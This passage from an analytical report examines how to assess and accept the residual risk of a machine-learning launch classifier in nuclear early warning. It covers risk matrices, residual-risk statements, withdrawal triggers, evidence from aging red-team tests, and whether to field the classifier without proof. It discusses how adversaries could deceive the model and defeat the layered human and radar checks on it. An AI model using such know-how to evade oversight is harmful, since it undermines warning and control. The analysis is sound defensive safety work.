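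The sceptics seem right about totals. Nobody has a record of past warning models that would show whether claims doubted at 5 per cent turn out false one time in 20. A total is also easy to misread. A 23 per cent doubt about the top claim is not a 23 per cent chance of a missed warning, because an opponent would still have to find the flaw and decide to use it. But opponents look for flaws, so the two figures are likely to be closer than they would be for accidents.

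Reviewers can still use numbers to rank doubts. Each reviewer should write down a range for each claim before the team discusses it, because people tend to move toward the first figure they hear. If the program also wants a pass mark, the official who decides should set it before anyone makes an estimate. No reviewer could show that 4 per cent was wrong for a doubt first put at 5, yet making that cut to all five doubts would lower the upper limit on the total from 25 per cent to 20.

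## Writing the residual-risk statement and keeping it current

When the reviewers of the invented classifier have finished, the official who decides needs to see residual doubts and residual risks separately. A residual doubt is an unanswered question about the argument, such as whether the laboratory results hold for real scenes (C12). A residual risk is a known way to fail that remains after all measures and that a named authority knowingly accepts. For example, the first look at a launch may come late when more events arrive in a minute than the assessors can handle. Everyone understands the cause of this delay and roughly how long it would last.

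Kapusta and colleagues make a similar division between known residual risks and "risks related to the understanding of risks". The two are easy to blur. For example, "a low residual risk that laboratory results do not transfer" sounds like a measurement even when nobody has measured the risk. An official who signs that statement accepts a risk of unknown size while believing it is small.

### The Pentagon's risk matrix

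American military programs already have a standard way to accept risk. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an engineering instruction, requires them to use the method in its own *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) for safety, health and environmental hazards. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the September 2023 amendment of the standard as the current version.

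Engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability, and the two ratings together give a risk level. "Catastrophic" severity covers a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of at least $10 million. The lowest severity category, "Negligible", covers minor injuries and losses under $100,000. Probability ranges from "Frequent" to "Improbable", which generally means less than one in a million.

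| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, "Eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists. Under the standard, training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level, so training assessors well would not let a program rate deception as "Eliminated".

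A risk's level determines who may accept it, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), a conference talk by a Booz Allen Hamilton consultant. The program manager accepts Low and Medium risks, a program executive officer accepts Serious ones, and only the Component Acquisition Executive, the top acquisition official of a military department, can accept High ones. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must formally agree beforehand, but the official may still refuse to accept the risk.

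The Air Force's program executive officers have been called Portfolio Acquisition Executives since 4 July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls each of them "the single accountable official" in a Pentagon news article, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026). Having a single accountable official makes it clear whom to blame, but it also means that the person who accepts a Serious risk is also responsible for delivering the system.

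The standard no longer contains the term "residual risk". Its predecessor defined residual mishap risk as the risk that remained after engineers had applied or exhausted every mitigation. According to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), the Pentagon dropped the term because a March 2007 policy required someone to accept a risk before any exposure to it. Gill adds that officials must accept the risk of the system in its current state, even if the program plans further measures.

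The residual-risk statement for a warning model has to be ready by the first live shift on which assessors see the scores. That shift counts as exposure even if the program calls it a trial, whereas silent running exposes nobody. The statement also cannot include the benefit of a better monitor that is due next spring.

### Why deception has no defensible probability

The matrix was designed for accidents. The standard defines a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury or damage, which excludes attacks. Kapusta and colleagues take most of their vocabulary from the standard but define a mishap as an event that results in harm, including harm to a mission. Their definition covers deception, but they keep the definition of risk as a combination of severity and probability, so someone still has to estimate the probability.

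Severity ratings do not help distinguish one deception from another, because one death and a nuclear war share the top category, and Air Force program offices may not change the severity definitions, according to NDIA (2014). For any hazard that could end in nuclear use, the probability rating alone therefore determines who signs. "Occasional" sends the decision to the acquisition executive, "Remote" to the program executive officer, and "Improbable" to the program manager.

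The program office chooses its own word for the residual risk. The Pentagon has independent technical risk assessments, in which a team outside the program's chain of command judges the risk, but the 2020 engineering instruction requires them only for major programs. The Space Force's false-track software cost $5.4 million, far less than a major program.

To see what "Improbable" would commit the program to, let $a$ be the probability that an adversary seriously tries to deceive the classifier while it is in service, and $s$ the probability that the attempt succeeds. The entry then requires

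$$a \times s < 10^{-6}.$$

Even if $a$ is only one in 1,000, $s$ must also be below one in 1,000. But an adversary who can rehearse without limit against a copy will mostly try only what has worked in rehearsal, so $s$ is probably high whenever an attempt takes place. If weaknesses are rare, that lowers $a$ instead, because an adversary who finds none will probably not try. The entry therefore depends mainly on whether a weakness exists that the adversary can find, which is the residual doubt about the argument, and on whether the adversary wants to use it. Estimating the latter means forecasting a foreign government's intentions, which could change within days in a crisis.

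Intelligence analysts estimate the likelihood of foreign actions all the time, and a rough figure is useful for comparing two designs that face the same opponent. Here, though, the figure would also determine which official signs. Two competent analysts' estimates of $a$ could easily differ by a factor of 1,000, and there is no record of past attempts to show which is right.

Under the standard, programs should use frequency data when they have them and the verbal descriptions of each level when they don't. The standard has no row for "unknown", so a program office that doesn't know which level applies must still choose one, even though it can't defend the choice. Slides from 2024 published by NDIA mention 62 gaps in the standard and a possible successor, but an office that wants to field a model now cannot wait for it.

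### What to write instead of a probability

Conditional statements of residual risk leave out the probability that an adversary attempts manipulation. For the classifier with the simpler display, where a first look takes six seconds, one example is "If 60 events arrive together and the real launch comes last, an assessor first looks at it after 84 seconds." Testers can check this, and it remains true whatever the adversary intends. But such statements cover only conditions that somebody has thought of, and a long list of them can look complete when it is not.

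A program can also report attacker effort, meaning the amount of work that defeated the model or failed to. Suppose that six testers with full knowledge of the classifier worked for ten weeks without lowering a score by more than 0.10. That is 2,400 hours, a little more than one person's working year. This figure is less impressive than "extensive adversarial testing" because the official can compare it with the effort a hostile state could make. It also goes out of date quickly, for reasons given below.

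A residual-risk statement can describe the worst credible consequence without estimating its likelihood. If a disguise fooled both the classifier and the assessors, the warning centre might learn of an attack only from radar, and leaders would lose minutes of a missile flight that lasts at most 30 minutes. If harmless events were mistaken for launches, officers might order crews to their aircraft, as they did in 1980. Describing the worst case helps in deciding how senior the signatory should be, but it is much less useful for choosing between designs, because nearly every component of a warning system has the same worst case.

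The remaining option is to write "unknown". Officials tend to dislike this, with some reason, since a program could write it everywhere and stop investigating. To prevent that, the program can state what evidence would settle each unknown and why it doesn't have that evidence. For example, to settle whether laboratory results hold in real scenes, the program would need recordings of disguised foreign launches, which no one can collect on demand.

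A hazard of unknown probability also needs a rule for who signs. The safest rule is to put it in the worst row of the matrix, which makes the risk High for any hazard with nuclear consequences and sends it to the Component Acquisition Executive. This would slow some programs down, but it would also remove the incentive to write "Improbable", because a program that could not prove that guess would need the same signature as one that admitted it did not know.

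### The statement

The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the evidence for a system should yield a short output: what the system can do, under which conditions, by which criteria, on what evidence and assumptions, and which changes call for restriction or fresh validation. That is a good start, but it was written for robots. A warning model's statement also has to record whom the case leaves out and who disagreed. In full, it needs:

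- the known weaknesses;
- the adversaries that the threat model excludes;
- the claims that lack adequate support;
- the other sensors and people on which the system depends;
- the limits on use;
- the reviewers' dissent;
- the authority who accepts the risk;
- an expiry date;
- the conditions for withdrawal.

Much of the material for this statement should already exist. The defeater cards that Gohar and colleagues propose have places for the remaining risk, the events that should reopen a question and the objections that reviewers raised. Copying these entries into the statement also lets a later reader trace each sentence back to the argument that produced it.

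The invented statement below assumes that the program has adopted the simpler display and that reviewers have repeated their objection about tired assessors. If fatigue makes a first look take nine seconds instead of six, each assessor completes six looks in a minute, and four assessors complete 24.

> This residual-risk statement covers version 4.1 of the launch-event classifier. Four trained assessors may use its scores to order infrared events on their screens, but nobody may use the scores for alerts, tracking or missile defence. If more than 40 events arrive in a minute, an assessor may first look at a real launch more than 60 seconds late, and if assessors are tired, 25 events may be enough to cause this delay. A low score may also lead an assessor to dismiss a real launch. We lack adequate evidence that our list of attack routes is complete, that foreign launches have not biased the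 training data, that laboratory results hold for real scenes, or that no single cause defeats both the classifier and the checks on it. In ten weeks, six testers could not lower a score by more than 0.10, but we give no probability for deception. Radar is the only check that uses no infrared data, and it may see a missile too late. At worst, the centre learns of an attack from radar, minutes late. This statement does not cover adversaries who can alter the data links, software or display, or who have an assessor's help. One reviewer, a former assessor, would hide the scores during alerts because nobody has tested assessors in a real crisis, and her full opinion follows this statement. The centre's commander will remove the scores if anyone changes the classifier, sensors, staffing or role, if anyone may have tampered with the software, if a new attack works on a copy, or if an assessor dismisses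 a real launch. Laboratory results lapse on 31 March 2027, and this approval lapses on 30 September 2027. The Component Acquisition Executive has accepted these risks with the agreement of the centre's commander.

A real statement would carry two people's names, though the choice of signatories is debatable. An acquisition executive buys warning systems but does not act on warnings, and the commander who does act on them can only agree or object. Because a President would depend on the result, there is a reasonable case for having the Secretary of Defense sign too.

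The 27-word dissent is the part a program office would most like to shorten. But it is the only place the official can learn that the majority rejected a cheaper option, hiding the scores during alerts, and the official may well ask why.

### A weak version

Here is another invented statement about the same classifier and the same evidence:

> Rigorous testing found no significant vulnerabilities. Successful manipulation is Improbable, so the overall risk is Medium. Trained assessors remain in the loop and will catch any errors. Planned upgrades will reduce the risk further. The program accepts the remaining risk and will review it as necessary.

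Every sentence in it would pass unnoticed in most program documents.

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Rigorous testing" | It omits who tested, for how long, and with what knowledge of the design |
| "no significant vulnerabilities" | The program decides what is significant, so any weakness can drop out of the count |
| "Improbable" | It commits the program to less than one in a million with no data, and it moves the decision down to the program manager |
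| "Medium" | It hides a nuclear consequence behind a label that also fits a minor injury |
| "will catch any errors" | The classifier sets the order in which assessors look, and they may have trained on the same archive |
| "Planned upgrades" | The official has to accept the system as it stands |
| "The program accepts" | No person is accountable, and the office that built the classifier approves its own risk |
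| "as necessary" | There is no date and no trigger, so nobody ever has to act |

The weak version also doesn't mention excluded adversaries or dissent. These omissions are harder to notice than a bad sentence, because the reader has to know what the statement should include. A fixed list of headings helps because the writer has to put something under each one, and someone can later show that an entry such as "Dissent: none" is false.

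### What ends the approval

Gill notes that an acceptance holds only for a given system configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. New knowledge can also end an acceptance. The passage of the standard that AcqNotes reproduces requires the appropriate authority to accept the revised risk if mishap reports, user feedback or experience with similar systems show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought. For the classifier, five events matter most.

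| Event | What it undermines | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Every test result for the old version | The display blocks the new version until it has its own approval |
| New or recalibrated sensor | The claim that real launches score at least 0.80 without interference (C9), which rests on data from the old sensor | The commander removes the scores until the classifier passes tests on the new data |
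| Newly published attack | The claim that adaptive tests found no drop above 0.10 (C11) | Testers try the method on a copy within 14 days, and the scores go off if it works or if they need longer |
| Stolen weights | The claim that the adversary cannot alter the links, software or display (C25) | The commander removes the scores until engineers have matched the installed software to the tested copy |
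| Changed role | The top claim itself | The program writes a new case |

The entry on stolen weights is needed because an intruder who could read the files may also have been able to change them, and the case assumes that nobody can. The loss of a copy does not itself damage the argument about the model's behaviour, because the threat model already gives the adversary a copy of the classifier.

Revising the statement when new attacks are published accounts for those that academics and security companies disclose, but an adversary who discovers a method will keep it secret. This approach also needs a named person with time set aside to read the literature and judge which results apply to infrared data.

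Some changes happen gradually, with no single event to mark them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that each monitored condition specify the assumption at stake, the signal and how often to check it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person responsible. For staffing, the assumption is that four assessors are on duty, the signal is the duty roster at the start of each shift, and the threshold is any number below four. The shift leader has 15 minutes to call in a replacement and otherwise removes the scores. A general instruction to "ensure adequate staffing" would not oblige anyone to act.

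How strictly a program can enforce withdrawal depends on how much disruption withdrawal would cause. Gill observes that when a new hazard appears in a fielded system, the program must either accept it for a while or ground the fleet, which commanders generally will not tolerate. She suggests accepting the risk for a fixed period, with funding and a deadline for the repair. The classifier is easier to withdraw, because assessors still see every event without its scores. That advantage will fade if the centre reorganises its work around the scores. The centre could preserve it by running a shift without scores every week or so and recording how the assessors manage.

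The same survey would allow operation to resume only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed the authority. It also warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. Renewal at the September 2027 expiry date should therefore depend on new tests and a new look at the threat. The natural argument for renewal will be that the classifier has run for a year without trouble, but an opponent waiting to act would leave the same record.

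### Models that change in service

Some buyers want software that keeps changing. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Defense Innovation Unit's call for a tool to merge space and missile data, lists automated retraining and deployment among the features that would set a proposal apart. The Unit also asks for software that will "continuously update weapons-system performance models in real time", but these models describe how foreign weapons perform, so the phrase does not mean that the software retrains itself.

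The Department of Defense must certify software before nuclear operations and keep evaluating it afterwards, which conflicts with frequent retraining. A program that adopts the surety rules by analogy would face the full conflict. If its software retrained itself every night, it would produce 365 versions a year, but one team reviewing them in sequence at six weeks each could approve only eight.

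Real-time updates can change a warning model's behavior without retraining. For example, a model might compare each event with stored data on a foreign missile's burn time. If that data changes, the same event can get a different score even though the weights are identical. A check that compares only the weights with the approved copy would miss the change. The definition of a model version therefore has to include the reference data.

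The Pentagon's engineering instruction requires programs to log every change and keep an audit trail of design decisions. This would at least show what had changed and when, but logging a change is not the same as approving it. One workable compromise might be to freeze the approved version while a second copy runs silently and updates continuously. Reviewers would compare the two at fixed intervals and approve the newer one if the comparison justified it. The version in use would always lag behind, so if a state introduced a new missile soon after an approval, the classifier would never have seen it. Until a newer version was approved, assessors would need to hear about the missile from a person.

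### Why effort-based evidence ages

Unlike a file fingerprint, which will mean the same thing in five years, a statement that six testers found nothing in ten weeks will become weaker evidence over time. It depends on how hard they looked and the tools they had, and those tools are improving quickly.

One common measure, from the American research group METR, is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For a rough calculation, suppose this length doubles every four months, or grows eightfold in a year.

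If the longest single task in the laboratory search took a tester $E$ hours, and AI systems can now handle tasks of $h$ hours, the number of months until they can handle that one is

$$m = 4\,\log_2\frac{E}{h}.$$

With $E = 40$ and $h = 5$, three doublings are enough, so $m$ is 12 months. With $h = 10$, $m$ is 8 months. The total of 2,400 hours gives no extra protection, because the work consists of many smaller tasks, and an adversary can run many copies of a system on them at once. By the time the approval lapses, repeating the whole search might take computing time instead of a year of an expert's work, and the adversary could then search much more widely.

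C25 goes out of date in the same way. It depends on the cybersecurity office's reports that the adversary cannot alter the software, and those reports are based partly on how much work an intrusion takes.

The calculation is rough because the doubling time is an assumption and METR's tasks are mostly software work that does not include deceiving an infrared sensor. METR's usual measure requires a system to succeed half the time, but an attacker who can check the results needs only one success, so the evidence may go out of date sooner than the formula predicts.

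The physical effort an attack requires should remain an obstacle for longer than the analysis. An adversary may need only an afternoon to find a data pattern that lowers the score, but it must still build something that produces the pattern at a real launch, and perhaps flight-test it where other countries can watch. It would help to give one figure for hours of analysis and another for equipment, launches and exposure. The second figure is less precise because it comes mostly from intelligence estimates, but an official could rely on it for longer.

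The invented statement therefore makes the laboratory results valid for six months and the rest of the approval valid for twelve. At the assumed rate, the length of task that AI systems can handle grows about 2.8 times in six months. Over the 18 months that the IAEA allows between threat reviews, it would grow more than twentyfold. The testers who repeat the work in March should use the best AI tools they can get, and the report should name those tools and give the date so that later readers can tell how old the result is.

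## Whether evidence short of a proof can be enough

The official who signs the residual-risk statement for the invented classifier accepts four claims that nobody could support. A critic might say that nobody should sign it, and that a learned component belongs in nuclear warning only after its makers have proved that an adversary cannot deceive it. Surety rules do not require such a proof, because their definition of "prevent" disclaims absolute assurance. But the rules could be too lenient in general, or too lenient for warning.

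### What a proof would establish

A proof shows that a mathematical description has some property, provided that certain assumptions hold. In the 1940s Claude Shannon gave such a proof for the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each message with a random key. He proved that an eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the message except perhaps its length. The proof assumes that the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never used twice. During the Second World War, Soviet suppliers issued some pages of key twice. Shannon's theorem is still true, but it does not apply to messages encrypted with reused pages, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

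*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes how engineers can prove that a software design has a useful property, such as that its parts never block one another permanently, or that a finished program matches its specification. A proof may contain a mistake, and finding the mistake doesn't show how bad the software is. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce that problem. They were more concerned that a proof covers only a formal description of the product and its surroundings. In 1996, for example, the first Ariane 5 rocket failed because of guidance software carried over from Ariane 4. The software may well have been correct for the older rocket, but the new one flew differently.

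They also thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, although they knew of no such problem in 1993. Tools have improved greatly since, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

A more basic difficulty with a warning model is deciding what to prove. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, note that machine learning is most useful where nobody can describe analytically how the data relate to the result. Developers train a launch classifier because they cannot write down an exact rule for what a launch looks like. A proof that the classifier recognises every launch would need that rule as its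 specification, and developers who had the rule could probably use it directly instead of training a classifier. Robustness certificates avoid this problem by proving only that the model's answer stays the same within a defined set of changes.

Even a proof of the right property would leave open whether the real sensor, the training data and the adversary match its assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating that doubt separately and counting the system as failed whenever an assumption is false. If $F$ means that the adversary can break one of the limits in the top claim, and $A$ means that all the assumptions hold, then

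$$\Pr(F) \le \Pr(F \mid A) + \Pr(\text{not } A).$$

A proof rules out weaknesses inside the set of changes the laboratory studied, but it does not make real disguises less likely to fall outside that set. Suppose reviewers see a 10 per cent chance that real disguises fall outside the set, and a 3 per cent chance that good testers missed a weakness inside it. The total doubt is then at most 13 per cent, and a perfect proof would lower that limit only to 10 per cent. A proof would help much more if the testers were poor and the chance of a missed weakness were 40 per cent, because it would lower the limit from 50 per cent to 10.

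Proof is most practical where the specification is simple. Two examples, both about ordinary software, are that every event reaching the warning centre appears on a screen and that the display blocks scores from an unapproved version. With the simpler display, the limit on delay depends on the first requirement, so the program should try to prove it.

### Four things that institutions accept without proof

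Nuclear institutions already depend on several things that nobody has proved.

| What they accept | Claim | Evidence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers that protect command links | Nobody without the key can read or forge a message in any useful time | Long study by expert codebreakers who have failed to break them | The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's chief information officer, who set the standards |
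| Guard forces at power reactors | The guards can defeat a defined threat "with high assurance" | Mock attacks, inspections and training records | The plant's operator, under a licence from the NRC |
| American warheads | They remain safe and reliable without a new nuclear test | More than 1,000 earlier tests, laboratory experiments, simulation and inspection of dismantled samples | The directors of the three weapons laboratories, who report every year |
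| The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor | It fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, the most that regulators would credit | Careful production, independent checking and testing | The operator, with the nuclear inspectorate's consent |

**Ciphers.** The ciphers on nuclear command links are secret, but the Advanced Encryption Standard is public. The National Security Agency approved it for top-secret information in 2003, although nobody has proved it secure. The best published attack on the full cipher with its shortest key takes about a quarter of the work of trying every key, which is still far more than anyone can do. Cryptographers also attack weakened versions, which lets them see how much margin is left and whether it is shrinking. In theory, they can break a version with 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling.

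People trust such a cipher because it has withstood repeated attacks, whereas the retested defences for learned models have generally failed. A cipher's designers can strengthen it by adding rounds, which takes little extra computation, but making a classifier more robust usually reduces its accuracy. A classifier also has no equivalent of a cipher's key, which the owner can replace if it is stolen.

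A method that has withstood years of study can still fail suddenly. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, in about an hour on one processor core, after a decade of public study. Some engineers now run a new method alongside an older one so that an attacker has to break both, and that practice suits a warning model too.

**Guard forces** are the closest match, because their opponent also plans. The NRC stages mock attacks at each American power reactor at least every three years. In these, a trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach vital equipment. Nobody can prove that the guards would win a real fight, but the NRC accepts the evidence because the threat is defined in writing, the trial is live, and inspectors repeat it. For nuclear weapons, the Department of Defense requires layers of security, procedures and design features chosen through risk analysis,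 and the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies a threat assessment every year.

A warning program can do all of this, and testing by a red team that knows the classifier's design is a form of mock attack. But guards, unlike the classifier, can change tactics during an attack, and attackers have no exact copy of the guards to rehearse against.

A weakness of these exercises is that guards usually know one is coming. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them 82 years old, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. Some cameras were broken, and the guards had become used to false alarms. Warning assessors could lose their alertness in the same way, and an announced trial would probably not show it.

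The United States last conducted a nuclear explosive test in September 1992 and has certified its warheads without one since. Each year the laboratory directors report on the condition of the weapons and say whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve a doubt about them. Their reports go through the Secretaries of Energy and Defense to the President. Under the Department of Defense's surety instruction, an assistant secretary also prepares annual reports on surety and certification, which include assessments of cyber, supply-chain and emerging technological threats.

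Weapons scientists compare a margin $M$ with an uncertainty $U$, and want $M/U$ to be well above 1. If a component needs some minimum energy to work, $M$ is how far its expected energy exceeds that minimum, and $U$ is how wrong the estimate could be. In the original argument for the classifier, the lowest score of a real launch is 0.12 above the threshold, and the assumed drops of 0.10 through the scene and 0.02 through training also total 0.12. The ratio is exactly 1, which is too low by that standard.

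The ratio is also less trustworthy for a classifier. The figure of 0.10 is only the largest drop that the classifier's testers found, and an attacker looking for weak points could find a larger one. The physicists' uncertainty about plutonium comes from nature rather than from an opponent. Weapons scientists also have data from full-scale tests of designs close to those in service, and no program has a comparable record of learned warning models under attack. The part that carries over is the yearly duty to say whether the evidence is still good enough. The classifier's reviewers should have the same duty, and the scores should be turned off if the answer is no.

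In 1989 the government told Parliament that the planned Sizewell B reactor would have a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system for the "less unlikely" faults (Hansard, 1989). According to a later answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

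Littlewood and Strigini report that the reactor's protection system needed a failure probability of one in 10 million per demand, and that British guidelines never credited safety-critical software with better than one in 10,000. If the two systems fail independently, the cap leaves the second system to supply one in 1,000:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}.$$

The cap also appears in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which gives one in 10,000 as the best figure anyone can justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system with current techniques. A claim at that level might need about 50,000 tests without a failure for 99 per cent confidence. The guide also recommends a second system that does not use computers. If the independent checks find many errors, correcting them is not enough, because they cast doubt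 on the whole production process. Anyone relying on the cap should confirm the figure in the current edition, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which is due for review in December 2026.

Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that common-cause failures, not random breakdowns, limited the reliability claimed for each system. The assessors assigned the common-cause rates, so part of the final figure was a judgement. At about the same time, French regulators gave their reactor software no reliability figure. They assumed it could fail completely and required a different system to back it up for the more frequent faults.

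The part of this precedent that carries over best is that the regulator caps how much anyone may rely on the component, however good the evidence looks, and a different kind of system backs it up. The probability calculation does not carry over. The designers could leave the rarest faults to the computer alone because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years, met by a system that fails once in 10,000 demands, leads to an accident once in 100 million years. But an adversary would choose precisely the conditions that the backup does not cover, so those conditions would not stay rare. For deception, the equivalent of the cap is to give the model no credit and check whether the rest of the system still stays within its limits.

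### The case for refusing

The simplest argument for refusal is that nobody agrees on what "cannot be deceived" means for a model that looks at the physical world. Researchers have defined it for small changes to the data, but an adversary would not make changes of that kind. Without a definition, the program cannot prove the property or even test it properly. This is a good reason to reject a claim that the model cannot be deceived, but limits on the whole system are easier to define. For example, "an assessor looks at every real launch within 60 seconds" has a clear meaning however the adversary disguises the launch.

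The poor record of defences is the strongest evidence for refusal. Most of the retested defences were for image or language models. A classifier of infrared events has a simpler task and might do better, but nobody has shown this, and a program that expects to be an exception should produce evidence for it. The record counts against any argument that needs the model to withstand an opponent, though it has less force against one that assumes the opponent will defeat the model.

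The argument about untestable reliability dates from the early 1990s. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours, so engineers who test one copy can expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Finding and fixing errors during testing doesn't help enough. Using data on six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding only the last error that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

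Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by starting from an observer who knows nothing about the system in advance. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand. Without other reasons for confidence, an observer needs a billion failure-free hours of testing for even odds of another billion. Prior knowledge could supply some of the confidence, but someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the system will probably last a million must have more or less believed that before starting.

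A good development method doesn't provide enough prior knowledge either. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, that is about 92 per cent. No learned warning model is publicly known to have withstood a serious attempt at deception, so $n$ is zero and the formula gives one half, the value it assumes before there is any evidence.

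Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. The classifier is such a system, since only about five launches a month occur. To show a miss rate of one in a billion per ten-hour shift, testers would need about 69 million launches. This would take 80 days of computing at a tenth of a second per launch, the figure Butler and Finelli use in their examples. Time is therefore no longer the obstacle, but testers would have to simulate almost all of those launches and have software judge each answer. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the remaining doubt was now whether the test equipment and the software that judges the answers are trustworthy. Even 69 million ordinary launches would not include a disguise that only an opponent has thought of.

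Standards writers have largely accepted the point. IEC 61508, the international standard on the safety of electronic systems, recognises that showing ultra-high reliability by probabilistic testing is very difficult, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In 2011, however, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken fixed numerical limits from their earlier paper, and said the same limits could not apply to all systems. What anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They described the decision to field a system without full evidence as a judgement about acceptable risk that is as much political as technical. The 1993 argument therefore rules out giving the classifier a role that needs one-in-a-billion reliability, but it does not rule out a role that needs much less.

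The last argument for refusal is that a tidier screen does not seem worth even a tiny chance of contributing to a nuclear war. This is hard to dispute when the benefit is small, but the same reasoning would also rule out the present system, which nobody has proved safe. American satellites have watched for launches for about 55 years, and no false or missed warning has led to nuclear war. An observer who knew only this would put the chance of ten more such years at $55/65$, or about 85 per cent. The record alone is therefore weak evidence, though we also know that engineers understand the sensors and that officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

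Doing nothing also carries a risk, so the cost argument can't justify it. Under that argument, the official should still require a larger benefit when the evidence is thin.

### The case for accepting on conditions

Surety rules allow some leftover risk in weapons whose protective features work by known physics. It would therefore be inconsistent to refuse everything unproved, but this allowance doesn't show that any particular model is good enough. The rules also require designers to use approved safety technology "to the maximum extent practical", so a program that fields a classifier without the simpler display could not fairly cite the allowance.

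The more persuasive argument is that the system as a whole, rather than the model, must meet the reliability requirement. One way Littlewood and Strigini recommend around the testing problem is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need ultra-high reliability. The redesigned display already removes that need for the limit on delay.

But the other parts of the system may find the same cases hard. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini reported that programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a layer of defence fails on case $x$, and suppose the layers fail independently once the case is fixed. The probability that two such layers both fail is

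$$\mathrm{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathrm{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

which is larger than the independent figure whenever difficulty varies. Suppose that one launch in 100 is hard, that each layer misses half of the hard ones, and that neither misses any others. Each layer then misses one launch in 200. If their failures were independent, both would miss one in 40,000, but in fact both miss one in 400. An opponent would try to make every launch a hard one, and then both layers would miss one in four.

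This example would apply even if the assessor and the classifier had learned from entirely different launches. The best protection is a second layer for which different cases are hard. Radar is one such layer, since a missile that looks unusual in infrared is no harder for radar to track, but its data arrive too late to help with the assessor's first look.

Supporters also point out that the present system makes errors, so a classifier that improves on it should be welcome. The earlier cautions about baselines apply to this comparison too. Littlewood and Strigini add another, using an example close to nuclear warning, an alarm that alerts a human operator to danger. Its effect on risk depends on how often it gives false alarms, how often it misses real danger, how it presents alarms and how operators learn to use it. Comparing a new alarm with the old one would be easy only if the two behaved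 almost identically, which is not the case for a classifier that changes the order in which assessors see events. A program that wants to rely on the comparison should therefore change as little as possible at once, for example by adding the scores without also cutting the number of assessors or moving their training onto a new simulator.

On balance, the arguments seem to favor accepting evidence short of a proof when a wrong output would leave people the information and time to notice it, and refusing it when a wrong output would take away either. The decision therefore depends more on the model's role than on the model itself.

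### The verdict by role

Hruby and Miller also judge AI in nuclear systems by what it does. They rate tools for reliable communication and for decision support as relatively low risk, and say states should avoid using AI to launch a retaliatory strike automatically. This ranking is a judgement too, although a sensible one. They want rigorous tests against poisoned and deceptive data before any AI enters a nuclear weapon system, but in 2021 they described the methods for testing AI as very early-stage.

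A useful check for any role is to imagine that the adversary writes the model's output. If the system would still stay within its limits, the program does not need a proof. The table applies this check to four roles and separates what rests on evidence from what rests on judgement.

| Role | Verdict | Basis in evidence | Basis in judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole source of an alert | No | Defences usually fail when others retest them, and nothing else would catch the error in time | How much harm an alert does before someone cancels it |
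| Filter that can discard events | No | An assessor cannot recover an event that never appears | That discarding events gains too little over sorting them |
| Advisory score | Yes, on conditions | Timed trials of first looks, and tests or proof that every event appears | How large a burst an adversary could cause, how assessors behave in a crisis, and whether the benefit is worth the risk |
| Offline analysis | Yes | The results reach nobody on duty | That staff will keep it that way |

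**Sole source of an alert.** A model can be the sole source of an alert even when other sensors exist. If its alert sends crews to their aircraft and the first radar report arrives minutes later, the alert rests on the model alone for those minutes. A model that alerted forces directly would also remove the conference in which officers first discuss a detection. No evidence described so far would justify this role, and neither would better test results on the same model.

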